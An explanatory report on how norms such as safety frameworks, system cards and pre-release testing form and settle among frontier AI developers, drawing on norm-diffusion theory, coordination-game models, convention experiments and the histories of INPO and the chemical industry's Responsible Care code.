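# How norms of conduct form among new frontier AI developers, and how quickly they settle

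## What counts as a norm, and who counts as a new entrant?

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable available at the time. On a generous count, there were about fifteen in December 2026, and newcomers keep joining them. Governments regulate parts of what these companies do, but no authority covers all of it, so much of a developer's conduct before and after a release depends on what other developers do and expect. A practice is a norm when developers follow it because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not.

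The norms concern three practices. Rules of conduct are the limits a company publishes on how it develops and releases its models. Notification means telling a government, an affected party or another developer about a coming release or an incident. For example, Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Astra model found two unknown security flaws during testing in 2026, OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Shared testing means that several developers submit their models to the same tests or the same outside testers, so that others can compare the results. Shared testing is still taking shape. Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed their own criteria for outside evaluators, and Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* left open whether an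 industry standard would follow.

### Frameworks, tests, cards and weights

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The first dates from September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and most work in roughly the same way. The company picks a threat, such as help with building a biological weapon, describes the level of capability at which a model would make that threat seriously worse, and tests its models against that level. If a model reaches it, the company tightens security around the model's parameters and restricts what users can do with the model. If the company cannot reduce the risk enough, it halts the release or, in some frameworks, development. OpenAI uses two levels. It requires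 safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical", which means a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

All this depends on measurements from dangerous-capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that the model could complete it. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, since it can mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't try hard enough. Some frameworks therefore include a commitment to "elicitation", a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do.

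Pre-release testing, by the company or an outsider, checks a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the UK institute found ways round its cyber safeguards "within hours". OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Test results normally go into a system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Unlike a framework, which sets rules for models that may not exist yet, a card describes an existing model.

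An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also include the training data and code. A closed model such as Claude or GPT runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can change or withdraw it, but a developer cannot withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded.

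### Norms, laws, pledges and habits

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) observes that most international relations scholars who define the term use this definition or a similar one. The definition doesn't include why anyone complies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe both that others follow it and that others think people ought to. Tooth-brushing is not a norm on this account, because although nearly everyone does it, they don't do it because others do.

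System cards had become something like a norm by the summer of 2025. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without one, and researchers at two rivals objected in public. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor but found the affair "completely irresponsible" (Futurism, *Ring The Alarm*).

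Both men worked for competitors, so one can discount their indignation somewhat. The fact that Marks judged xAI by what the other labs did is better evidence of a norm, and so is the reply he received. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms prompt justifications, and that the United States would not need to explain its land mines in South Korea if there were no emerging norm against them. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions, but Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, insisted that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The norm was still loose. Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the cards for them, and had been criticized for it.

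Unlike a norm, a law binds a company whatever its rivals do, and a state enforces it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and to publish transparency reports. When Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, the Midas Project argued that it may have broken this law by failing to publish such reports, according to the Center for AI Safety. The alleged omission was similar to the one in 2025, when critics had appealed to industry practice and an international pledge instead of a statute.

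In a written pledge, a company states what it intends to do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay in which Amodei made the proposal. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, published the following month, still described the appointment of such evaluators as conditional. The pledge could become a norm, but only once companies let the evaluators in and any company that refused was expected to explain why.

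Quoting benchmark scores at a launch is closer to a habit than a norm. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 in November 2026 with graphs from nine benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi described them as somewhat selected to flatter the new models. A company with good scores gains from advertising them even if no rival does. The line between habit and norm is not perfectly sharp, since a launch without any scores would look odd, but customers would probably doubt the product before they condemned the company.

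Norms also belong to particular groups. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to the Chinese firms Zhipu and DeepSeek in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). It cautioned that the index scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already had regulations for advanced AI development. An observer may therefore learn less from a missing document at DeepSeek than from the same gap at xAI, whose peers expected one.

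### The kinds of entrant

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the core of the group that others join. In the 27 October ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next. A new entrant is a developer that has recently reached or approached their level. There are three kinds of entrant.

One kind of new entrant is a company founded to build frontier models, with no older business. Another is an established company new to the frontier, which arrives with customers, lawyers and a reputation from other work, and presumably its own ideas about disclosure. A third is a fast follower, which reaches capabilities close to the leaders' some months after them and releases its models' weights. DeepSeek described itself in nearly these terms in April 2026, when it published the weights of its V4 model with a report that put the model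 three to six months behind the frontier, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*.

| Developer | Home | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States | Already established at the frontier |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | New company, now inside an older one |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | New company that releases open weights |
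| Meta | United States | Established company new to the frontier |
| Amazon | United States | Established company that releases open weights |
| Alibaba | China | Established company with both open and closed models |
| Tencent, Baidu | China | Established companies approaching the frontier |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax | China | Fast followers with open weights |
| Mistral | France | Fast follower with open weights |

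Several of these placements are judgement calls. xAI, the clearest example of a new company, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but not those of Qwen4-Max, launched in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Amazon is an old company that has behaved like a fast follower, though a slower one than Moonshot. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that on 3 December Amazon's Ergo model was 177 days behind the closed frontier and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Mistral is the only European developer in the table. The case for including it relies on reports such as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, which covers finance work and reports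 a benchmark win for Kimi but none for Mistral.

Which companies count as frontier developers also depends on the measure used. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces a November ranking from Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Google took the first three places and Meta the fourth, ahead of every Anthropic model, and OpenAI had nothing in the top ten. Few people would conclude that OpenAI had left the frontier, but whether a company like Meta counts as having reached it can depend on the ranking chosen.

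### When a norm has settled

A settled norm meets four checks:

1. Wide adoption: most of the group follows the practice.
2. Specificity: an outsider can tell whether a given company has followed it.
3. Cost: companies keep to it when it delays a product or loses them money.
4. Newcomers: companies that reach the frontier take it up as a matter of course.

The adoption rate depends on which companies are counted. METR reports that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, compared with twenty that had promised to under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge first signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That gives a rate of 60 percent. The table above lists the frontier group of a year later, and only six of the twelve are among its fifteen companies, which gives a rate of 40 percent. The other six publishers include Naver, G42 and Cohere, whose models do not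 compete for the top of the rankings. It also matters which companies adopt a norm, not just how many. Finnemore and Sikkink found that international norms rarely take off before a third of states adopt them, but also that some states are critical, as producers of land mines are to a ban on them.

The same frameworks do worse on specificity. By METR's count, all twelve address accountability and safeguards at release, but only seven commit to full elicitation in their tests. The wording also varies in how firmly it binds the company. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, which does forbid something, though "sufficiently" is open to argument. xAI's document outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and it is hard to see how anyone could break such a rule. *International AI Safety Report 2026*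 (2026) likewise finds the frameworks similar in approach but different in how they define risk levels and how often they call for tests. These differences have consequences outside the companies because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, legislation now uses the frameworks as a point of reference.

Evidence is mixed on whether companies keep their rules when doing so is burdensome. OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that it had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections. By its own account, then, OpenAI followed its rule at the expense of a modest delay. Two months earlier, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development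 at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These findings are compatible because a pause would be far more disruptive than a few weeks' delay, and companies may keep the less burdensome parts of a rule while dropping the rest.

The newcomer check is the most demanding, and laws complicate it. If an entrant publishes a framework because California requires one, its conduct is evidence about the law. To learn about the norm, an observer has to look at what the entrant does beyond the legal minimum or where no law applies.

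Signing a pledge does not by itself meet any of the four criteria. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and eight of them had no published framework by December 2025. Pledges are usually worded broadly enough for very different companies to accept. Signing is easy because the pledge becomes hard to keep only later, when a company has a finished model waiting and a rival has just released its own. xAI, a newcomer, signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise of transparency about risk assessments, and fourteen months later released Grok 4 without a system card.

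The length of the unsettled period, the time between the first use of a practice and its becoming a settled norm, therefore depends on which check marks its end. For safety frameworks, the period starts in September 2023. It lasted eight months if it ended with the Seoul signatures, and at most 27 months if it ended when a majority of the signatories had published. If the check is whether companies keep specific rules even when doing so seriously disadvantages them, the period has not ended. Historical cases have the same ambiguity. Finnemore and Sikkink date the campaign for women's suffrage from 1848 and its tipping point from 1930, when twenty states had adopted it; some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. That period lasted 82 years or about a century, depending on the endpoint. For AI developers, an observer can also apply the newcomer check only when a newcomer appears,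 so a practice may look settled among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google only because no new developer has entered since they adopted it.

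## How do norms form without an authority, and what sets their speed?

States, like frontier developers, answer to no single authority, yet they have come to share norms on voting, slavery and the treatment of the wounded in war. The theory of how norms spread comes from studying states, organizations and games.

### From campaign to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. A norm emerges because particular people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, campaign for it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, argued that armies should treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Commanders were used to treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could spare the wounded and still win. He helped found what became the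 International Committee of the Red Cross. Campaigners generally need an organization like this to reach officials and the press.

The cascade starts when enough states, including some important ones, have adopted the norm. After that, other states adopt it even without a campaign at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. This can happen quickly. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and by December 124 had joined the treaty. A norm is internalized when people stop discussing it and comply almost automatically. Professional training helps, since it teaches doctors or soldiers what to value as well as what to do.

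Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement never did, although many of its campaigners also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms do better than vague ones, and they expect states that are insecure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly. If the same is true of companies, a little-known entrant should adopt new norms more eagerly than a very large company with a reputation from another business.

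Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle describes tipping, but they say that scholars have no theory to explain why norms tip or to predict where and when they will. Their threshold of one third of states is a pattern in past cases, and there is no particular reason it should hold for fifteen companies.

### Why organizations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that three pressures make organizations in the same field so similar. Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on, such as a government or a large funder. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn similar standards and take them from one employer to the next.

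Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* illustrates three pressures to conform with the example of WNET, New York's public television station. WNET relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had slashed, so it had a reason to conform and avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It also faced the other two pressures, because staff were moving between companies, and organizations tend to copy their competitors in uncertain times. Consulting firms also push organizations toward conformity.

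DiMaggio and Powell argue that the state and the professions are the main forces making organizations alike, whereas earlier theory credited market competition. A practice can therefore spread through an industry without being any better than the alternatives.

All three pressures act on AI developers. California's law is coercive. A company writing its first safety framework, with no agreed way to measure danger, has good reason to start from a rival's. Rival researchers applied normative pressure when they complained about Grok 4's missing system card. The twelve frameworks that METR compared are similar in outline, but any of these pressures could have made them so. The cause probably affects how long the similarity lasts. A company that copied its framework from a rival may well do the same if the rival weakens or drops its own, whereas one whose researchers insist on the framework would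 have to overcome their resistance first.

### The critical share

Neither account gives the number of adopters a norm needs. Economists approach that problem through coordination games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one pattern is stable. Driving on the left, for example, works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of conventions on such games, and *Evolution of language* gives the usual definition of a convention as a pattern that everyone follows and expects others to follow. The economist Peyton Young added an explanation of how a group arrives at one. In his model, each player remembers a limited number of past encounters, chooses the best reply to them, and occasionally makes a mistake.

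Unlike driving on an agreed side of the road, a safety practice burdens a firm even when every other firm follows it. Suppose a firm gains Bx − c from keeping the practice and 0 from not keeping it, where x is the share of other firms that keep it, B is the benefit of keeping it when all the others do, and c is the burden of keeping it (delay, staff time, embarrassing disclosures). A firm then gains from keeping the practice when x exceeds the critical share, c/B.

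B includes only benefits that a company misses if it doesn't follow the practice. If careful testing by most developers makes the public trust AI companies in general, that trust gives no company a reason to test, because a company that skips the tests enjoys it too. B does include sales to customers who buy only from companies that test, and avoiding the criticism that falls on a company that stands out. If c is greater than B, the practice cannot sustain itself, however many firms start out with it.

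If B = 5 and c = 3, numbers chosen only for illustration, the critical share is 0.6. Suppose five firms all keep the practice. Each sees the other four keeping it and gains 5 − 3 = 2. Then five entrants without the practice arrive at once. Each original firm now sees four keepers among nine others. Its payoff from keeping the practice is 5 × 4/9 − 3, or about −0.78, so it does better to stop. Each entrant sees five keepers among nine others, a share of about 0.56, which is below 0.6, so it does not adopt the practice. Once one original firm stops, the share falls further for the rest, and soon nobody keeps the practice.

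If the same five entrants arrive one at a time, and each adapts before the next arrives, the norm survives. The first entrant sees all five original firms keeping the practice and adopts it. Until it does, each original firm sees four of the other five firms keeping the practice, which is still above 0.6. The next entrant sees six firms keeping it, and so on until all ten do.

| Arrivals | Share a keeper sees | Keeper's payoff from keeping | Share an entrant sees | Entrant's payoff from keeping | Result |
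|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entrant | 4/5 | 1.00 | 5/5 | 2.00 | All keep |
| Two at once | 4/6 | 0.33 | 5/6 | 1.17 | All keep |
| Three at once | 4/7 | −0.14 | 5/7 | 0.57 | Depends on who acts first |
| Five at once | 4/9 | −0.78 | 5/9 | −0.22 | Norm collapses |
| Five at once, penalty of 1 for not keeping | 4/9 | −0.78, against −1 for stopping | 5/9 | −0.22, against −1 for staying out | All keep |

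With three entrants, the newcomers want to adopt the practice while the original firms want to drop it. If a newcomer adopts it first, each original firm sees five of the seven firms following it and continues. If an original firm drops it first, the practice unravels. A difference of a few weeks could decide the outcome, and an observer who saw only the result might wrongly attribute it to the character of the companies.

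A penalty of 1 for not keeping the practice, whether from a law or from disappointed customers, lowers the critical share to (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Both 4/9 and 5/9 are above that, so the original firms keep the practice and the entrants adopt it. Once all ten keep it, each gains 2 and none incurs the penalty. The penalty works even though it is smaller than the cost of the practice, because it is needed only while the share is low.

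The model makes some strong assumptions. It counts every firm equally, but if customers compare a developer mainly with the market leaders, five small entrants barely change x. It also assumes that firms react only to what they see now. If all ten firms expected the others to keep the practice, they could all keep it from the first day and gain 2 each, so a credible announcement by the entrants might preserve the norm before they acted. Still, some companies have put a version of the model's basic logic into their safety frameworks, as a clause that lets a company relax its own rule if rivals do not follow a similar one.

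### How long the wait can be

With ten firms, the example has two stable states. One is where all of them keep the practice and none has a reason to stop, and the other is where none keeps it and a firm that starts alone loses 3. A group without the practice therefore stays that way until enough firms happen to try it together, and the waiting time is how long that takes.

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison 1993) builds on a model by the economists Kandori, Mailath and Rob. Players in the model respond to how others have been behaving, without looking ahead, and occasionally experiment. Given enough time, the group settles on the risk-dominant outcome, which is the better bet for a player who thinks the others are equally likely to go either way. In the example, such a firm expects x to be 0.5, so keeping the practice would yield −0.5. Not keeping it yields 0 when there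 is no penalty, so the group tends to settle on the outcome in which nobody keeps it. The penalty lowers that 0 to −1, which makes keeping the practice the better bet, and the group tends to settle on the norm.

The group can take a very long time to reach the favoured outcome. Suppose the penalty is in place, so that the critical share is 0.4, but none of ten firms keeps the practice yet. In each period a firm does whatever is best for it given what the others did in the previous period, except that one time in twenty it does the opposite. The others will follow only if at least four firms try the practice in the same period, which happens about once in 1,000 periods. If a period is a quarter of a year, the expected wait is about 240 years. With a hundred firms, at least forty must try it together, and the wait rises to about 10²⁵ periods. The group would not reach the favoured outcome in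 any relevant time, which is why Ellison finds that history largely determines behaviour when everyone in a large population interacts with everyone else.

Ellison showed that the wait can be short when players interact with only a few neighbours. If the hundred firms are in a ring and each watches only the two beside it, one neighbour keeping the practice is a share of 0.5, above the 0.4 a firm needs to join. Two adjacent firms trying the practice together are therefore enough to start it, instead of forty acting at once. The two sustain each other, and the firms on either side join in the next period. Some adjacent pair does this in about one period in five, and the practice then spreads round the ring in a few dozen periods.

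The same mechanism can destroy a norm. Without the penalty, the critical share is 0.6, so a firm in the ring drops the practice as soon as one of its two neighbours does. Watching only a few close rivals speeds up whichever outcome is risk-dominant, and for a costly practice without a penalty, that may well be the norm's collapse.

Frontier developers fit neither picture exactly. There are few of them, which shortens the wait, but most can see what the others publish, so their situation is closer to everyone interacting with everyone. They also do not experiment at random. In this model's terms, much of a norm entrepreneur's work is getting several members to try a practice at the same time, so that the group need not wait for this to happen by chance. The Seoul commitments did this for safety frameworks, at least among the companies that went on to publish one.

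Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, looked for limits on how long a new practice takes to spread that hold for networks of any size or shape. They found that it spreads quickly if its advantage over the old one is large enough and people's responses are noisy enough. For one standard form of noise, spreading takes fewer than 80 decisions per person on average if people err at least 5% of the time and the new practice's benefit is at least 150% greater than the old one's. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, note that this proof covered regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, and they extend the bound to other networks. The extension matters in practice because outsiders seldom know exactly who influences whom, and the links keep changing.

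An advantage of 150% is a demanding requirement. In a simple game where mismatched partners earn nothing, it corresponds to a critical share of about 0.29, well below the 0.6 in the example and below the 0.4 that the penalty produced. Kreindler and Young's result is therefore encouraging for practices that clearly benefit the company that adopts them, such as fixing a security flaw that customers worry about. It is much less encouraging for a practice that delays a company's release.

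### Experiments with strangers and names

Centola and Baronchelli (2015) tested parts of this theory on people in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*. They recruited volunteers online and put them in groups of 24, 48 or 96. In each round, software paired the players and showed both partners the same face, and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. Each player earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Players did not know how large their group was, and they were not paid for agreement across the whole group.

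In some groups, players met only the same four neighbours, arranged in a regular pattern or at random. These groups coordinated quickly at first, some reaching a 50% success rate by round 4, but then stalled. Rival names took hold in different parts of the network, and on average only a third of the players used the most popular one. In groups where anyone could meet anyone, players failed to coordinate more often at first, but in the groups of 24, more than 60% of players were using the same name by round 12, and everyone was using it by rounds 20 to 22. The single group of 96 took about as long as the groups of 24.

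This looks like the opposite of Ellison's result, since small neighbourhoods slowed agreement. Centola and Baronchelli attribute the difference to the choices players had. In earlier models, players choose between two norms with different payoffs, so a local cluster helps the better one get established. In their own study, players could invent any number of names, and no name was worth more than another, so the clusters produced rival conventions.

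AI developers face both kinds of choice. When they decide whether to test a model before release, their options have different benefits and drawbacks. Defining the risk levels in a framework or ordering the contents of a system card is closer to choosing a name, because companies would gain from doing the same thing even if no version were clearly best. On these details, developers that mostly watch others in their own country could end up with separate national conventions that each work well enough at home.

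Visibility can speed up the spread of a practice even without direct contact. In the experiment in *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations*, some participants could also see the influence of people who were socially close to them but not connected to them. An innovation then reached about 60% of participants in roughly a fifth of the steps it otherwise took, and 80% in less than a tenth. The paper equates this to cutting a year's diffusion to about a month, which assumes that each step in the experiment corresponds to a fixed amount of time outside it. The direction of the effect is more useful than the conversion. Published frameworks and system cards let a developer see what distant competitors do, so publication may speed up the spread of other practices as well.

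Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had pairs of people play a colour-matching game, and the pairs with more information took longer to form a convention. When the researchers then paired experienced players with a newcomer, conventions formed faster than before but did not reproduce the ranking of colours that the experienced player had used. An industry is very different from a pair of players, but the result suggests that an established player may speed up agreement with a newcomer without passing on its existing norm intact.

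### A tipping point near 25%

Replacing a convention is a different problem from forming one. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran the naming game with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. After each group had settled on a name, a planted minority, the confederates, began using a different name and never gave it up.

In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, it failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25% and 31%, it succeeded, and uptake of the new name ranged from 72% to 100%. In one pair of groups, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in this experiment was somewhere between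 the two. Earlier theories had put it anywhere from 10% to 40%.

The 25% threshold depends on players' memory and payoffs. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the model behind the prediction, in which each player uses the name that others have used most often in the last M encounters. With M at 12, which fits the study's participants well, the threshold in large groups is about 24%. It falls to little more than 10% when players remember only four encounters, and rises to 40% when they remember a hundred. If players value the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough.

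Memory matters in a group that newcomers keep joining. A company that has just reached the frontier has seen little of how the others behave, so a few recent cases may sway it more than they would an older rival. If the model carries over, a group with many newcomers is easier to tip towards either a stricter or a looser norm.

The experiments don't support the conclusion that four determined developers in a group of fifteen could change the industry's norms, even though four is just over 25% of the group. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value, and *Evolution of language* cautions that results from small laboratory studies are hard to apply outside the lab. Applying them to companies with money at stake raises more specific problems.

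The largest difference is that using a name costs nothing. Players in the naming game earn the most by following the convention, so they have no reason to cheat. A developer that follows a norm of testing has to pay for the tests even when every rival tests too, so it might prefer only to look as if it tested. It might also get away with this, because an outsider often cannot tell whether a company ran the tests it describes, or how hard it tried, whereas each player in the game saw exactly which name the partner had typed.

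The confederates also followed a script and lost nothing they cared about when a partner failed to match them, whereas a company that keeps to an unpopular practice can lose sales for as long as it does so. Players could not tell confederates from ordinary participants, but everyone in the AI industry knows who is campaigning and can suspect that a company recommends a rule because it would hurt competitors more than itself.

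The stakes in the 2018 experiment were also only ten cents a round, and players had equal power and no way to talk, bargain or complain. The game therefore tested conventions without the disapproval that distinguishes norms from them. Companies can lobby for a different rule, hire a rival's staff or sign an agreement, and any of these could move the threshold by more than the gap between 21% and 25%. The experiments do provide good evidence that a convention can look stable until shortly before it changes, so a norm's recent stability is a poor guide to whether it will last.

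### Does AI change too fast for norms?

The history of language offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) analyses 2,541 shifts in linguistic conventions over two centuries and finds that they happened in three ways. Sometimes an authority enforced the new form, and sometimes an informal institution promoted it without the power to enforce it. In the remaining cases, speakers adopted the new form by imitating each other, helped along by committed activists, and it took hold more slowly than in the other two.

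Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, applies the same three routes to AI and argues that the technology changes much faster than norms usually form. Governments struggle because they cannot foresee what they are regulating. Baronchelli's example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The act stayed in force for 31 years. Voluntary codes avoid this rigidity, but companies can leave them at will, as Twitter left the European Union's code on disinformation in May 2023.

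Informal institutions can move quickly, but Baronchelli sees drawbacks in that speed. Leading scientific publishers decided almost at once that ChatGPT could not be an author, and universities had to take a position as soon as students began to use it. Rules made this quickly are designed around the technology available at the time. Institutions also watch each other, so the rule that spreads may come from whoever moved first or has the most prestige. This is the mimetic pressure that DiMaggio and Powell describe, but here institutions have very little time to compare results.

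Unplanned norms tend to form in two phases. First, several alternatives compete, possibly for a long time and with frequent changes in the lead. Then one rapidly takes over. Baronchelli infers that norms for AI may appear suddenly and without early signs. The winner need not be the best alternative, since moderate differences in quality have little effect on which one prevails. Once it is in place, each member of the group has a reason to comply.

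Baronchelli does not measure how fast norms form or how fast AI changes, and most of his examples concern users, journals and schools. The publishers' ban on AI authors is in some ways evidence against him, because that norm formed very soon after the product that made it necessary. Rapid progress may help norms to form. In the models and the experiments, how soon a norm forms depends on the number of rounds in which members see what others do, and each release gives developers another round. Companies that release a model every few months will observe each other's conduct far more often than companies that build a new product every ten years.

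His argument is stronger about what a norm requires than about whether the norm exists. A norm of publishing a system card with each model can outlast many generations of models, but a norm of running a particular dangerous-capability test lasts only while the test can still distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. GPT-5.5 can already complete the UK institute's 32-step attack. When a test stops being informative, developers have to agree on a new one, and part of the unsettled period starts again. The specific norms that are easiest to check are also the ones that new models make obsolete soonest.

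## How long did other hazardous industries take to settle their norms?

In several older industries, as in AI now, one company's carelessness could harm the public and discredit every other company in the field. Some of these industries agreed on a common rule within about a year of an alarming event, while others took two decades. After agreeing, they usually still had to get newcomers and reluctant firms to follow the rule.

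### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction and human error melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident injured nobody, but it destroyed the reactor. American nuclear utilities decided that one bad operator could ruin them all and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

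Published accounts disagree about how quickly nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012) dates it to two weeks after the accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a model for the oil industry, gives December 1979. The later date is more likely. INPO's founders told the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, that they had seen the need for the institute in April and May, and according to an NRC memo (1979) they still had to win over the utilities' chief executives that summer.

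All US commercial nuclear plant operators have belonged to INPO since its founding, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). As the oil spill commission described the system, INPO sends about 20 people to each site every two years, many of them on loan from other utilities, and grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them every site's grade, and any executive whose plant scored a 4 must explain why on the spot.

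INPO took most of a decade to show that it could discipline a member. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the company's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

Financial incentives reinforced the peer pressure. The utilities' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO or prove they have equivalent oversight, and it charges lower premiums for sites with better grades. No utility has ever left INPO. In its 1979 memo, the NRC already expected INPO membership to be a condition of mutual insurance, so the utilities knew from the outset that staying out could cost them money.

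In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain how the industry changed. He argued that the utilities united against the unsafe operators among them. Their shared fate explains why a careful utility would police a careless one. But the careless one benefited from the others' care whether or not it complied, so its reason to comply came from the insurer and the regulator.

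By INPO's own figures, a typical plant in the early 1980s ran at 63% of its capacity and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. The NRC's rules and longer operating experience must account for part of the improvement. Blandford and May also point out that the industry was more likely to adopt safety measures that made plants run better, and less likely to adopt those that cost money immediately to prevent an uncertain disaster. They count INPO among those that failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that corrosion had eaten through all but three-eighths of an inch of a six-inch-thick reactor lid.

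For decades INPO had few newcomers. Now dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor, and Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many would-be builders have designs only on paper and may join once they need insurance. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which its chair justifies by the strength of the industry's safety culture, but inspections helped build that culture and reducing them would weaken that support.

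### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in October 1989. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

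The American companies wanted to repair their reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Repairing a reputation seems to be the usual motive. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

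Every member of the American association had to adopt Responsible Care, but a company could make chemicals without joining. The code covered more than 100 management practices, and each member set its own targets for cutting pollution and graded itself. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

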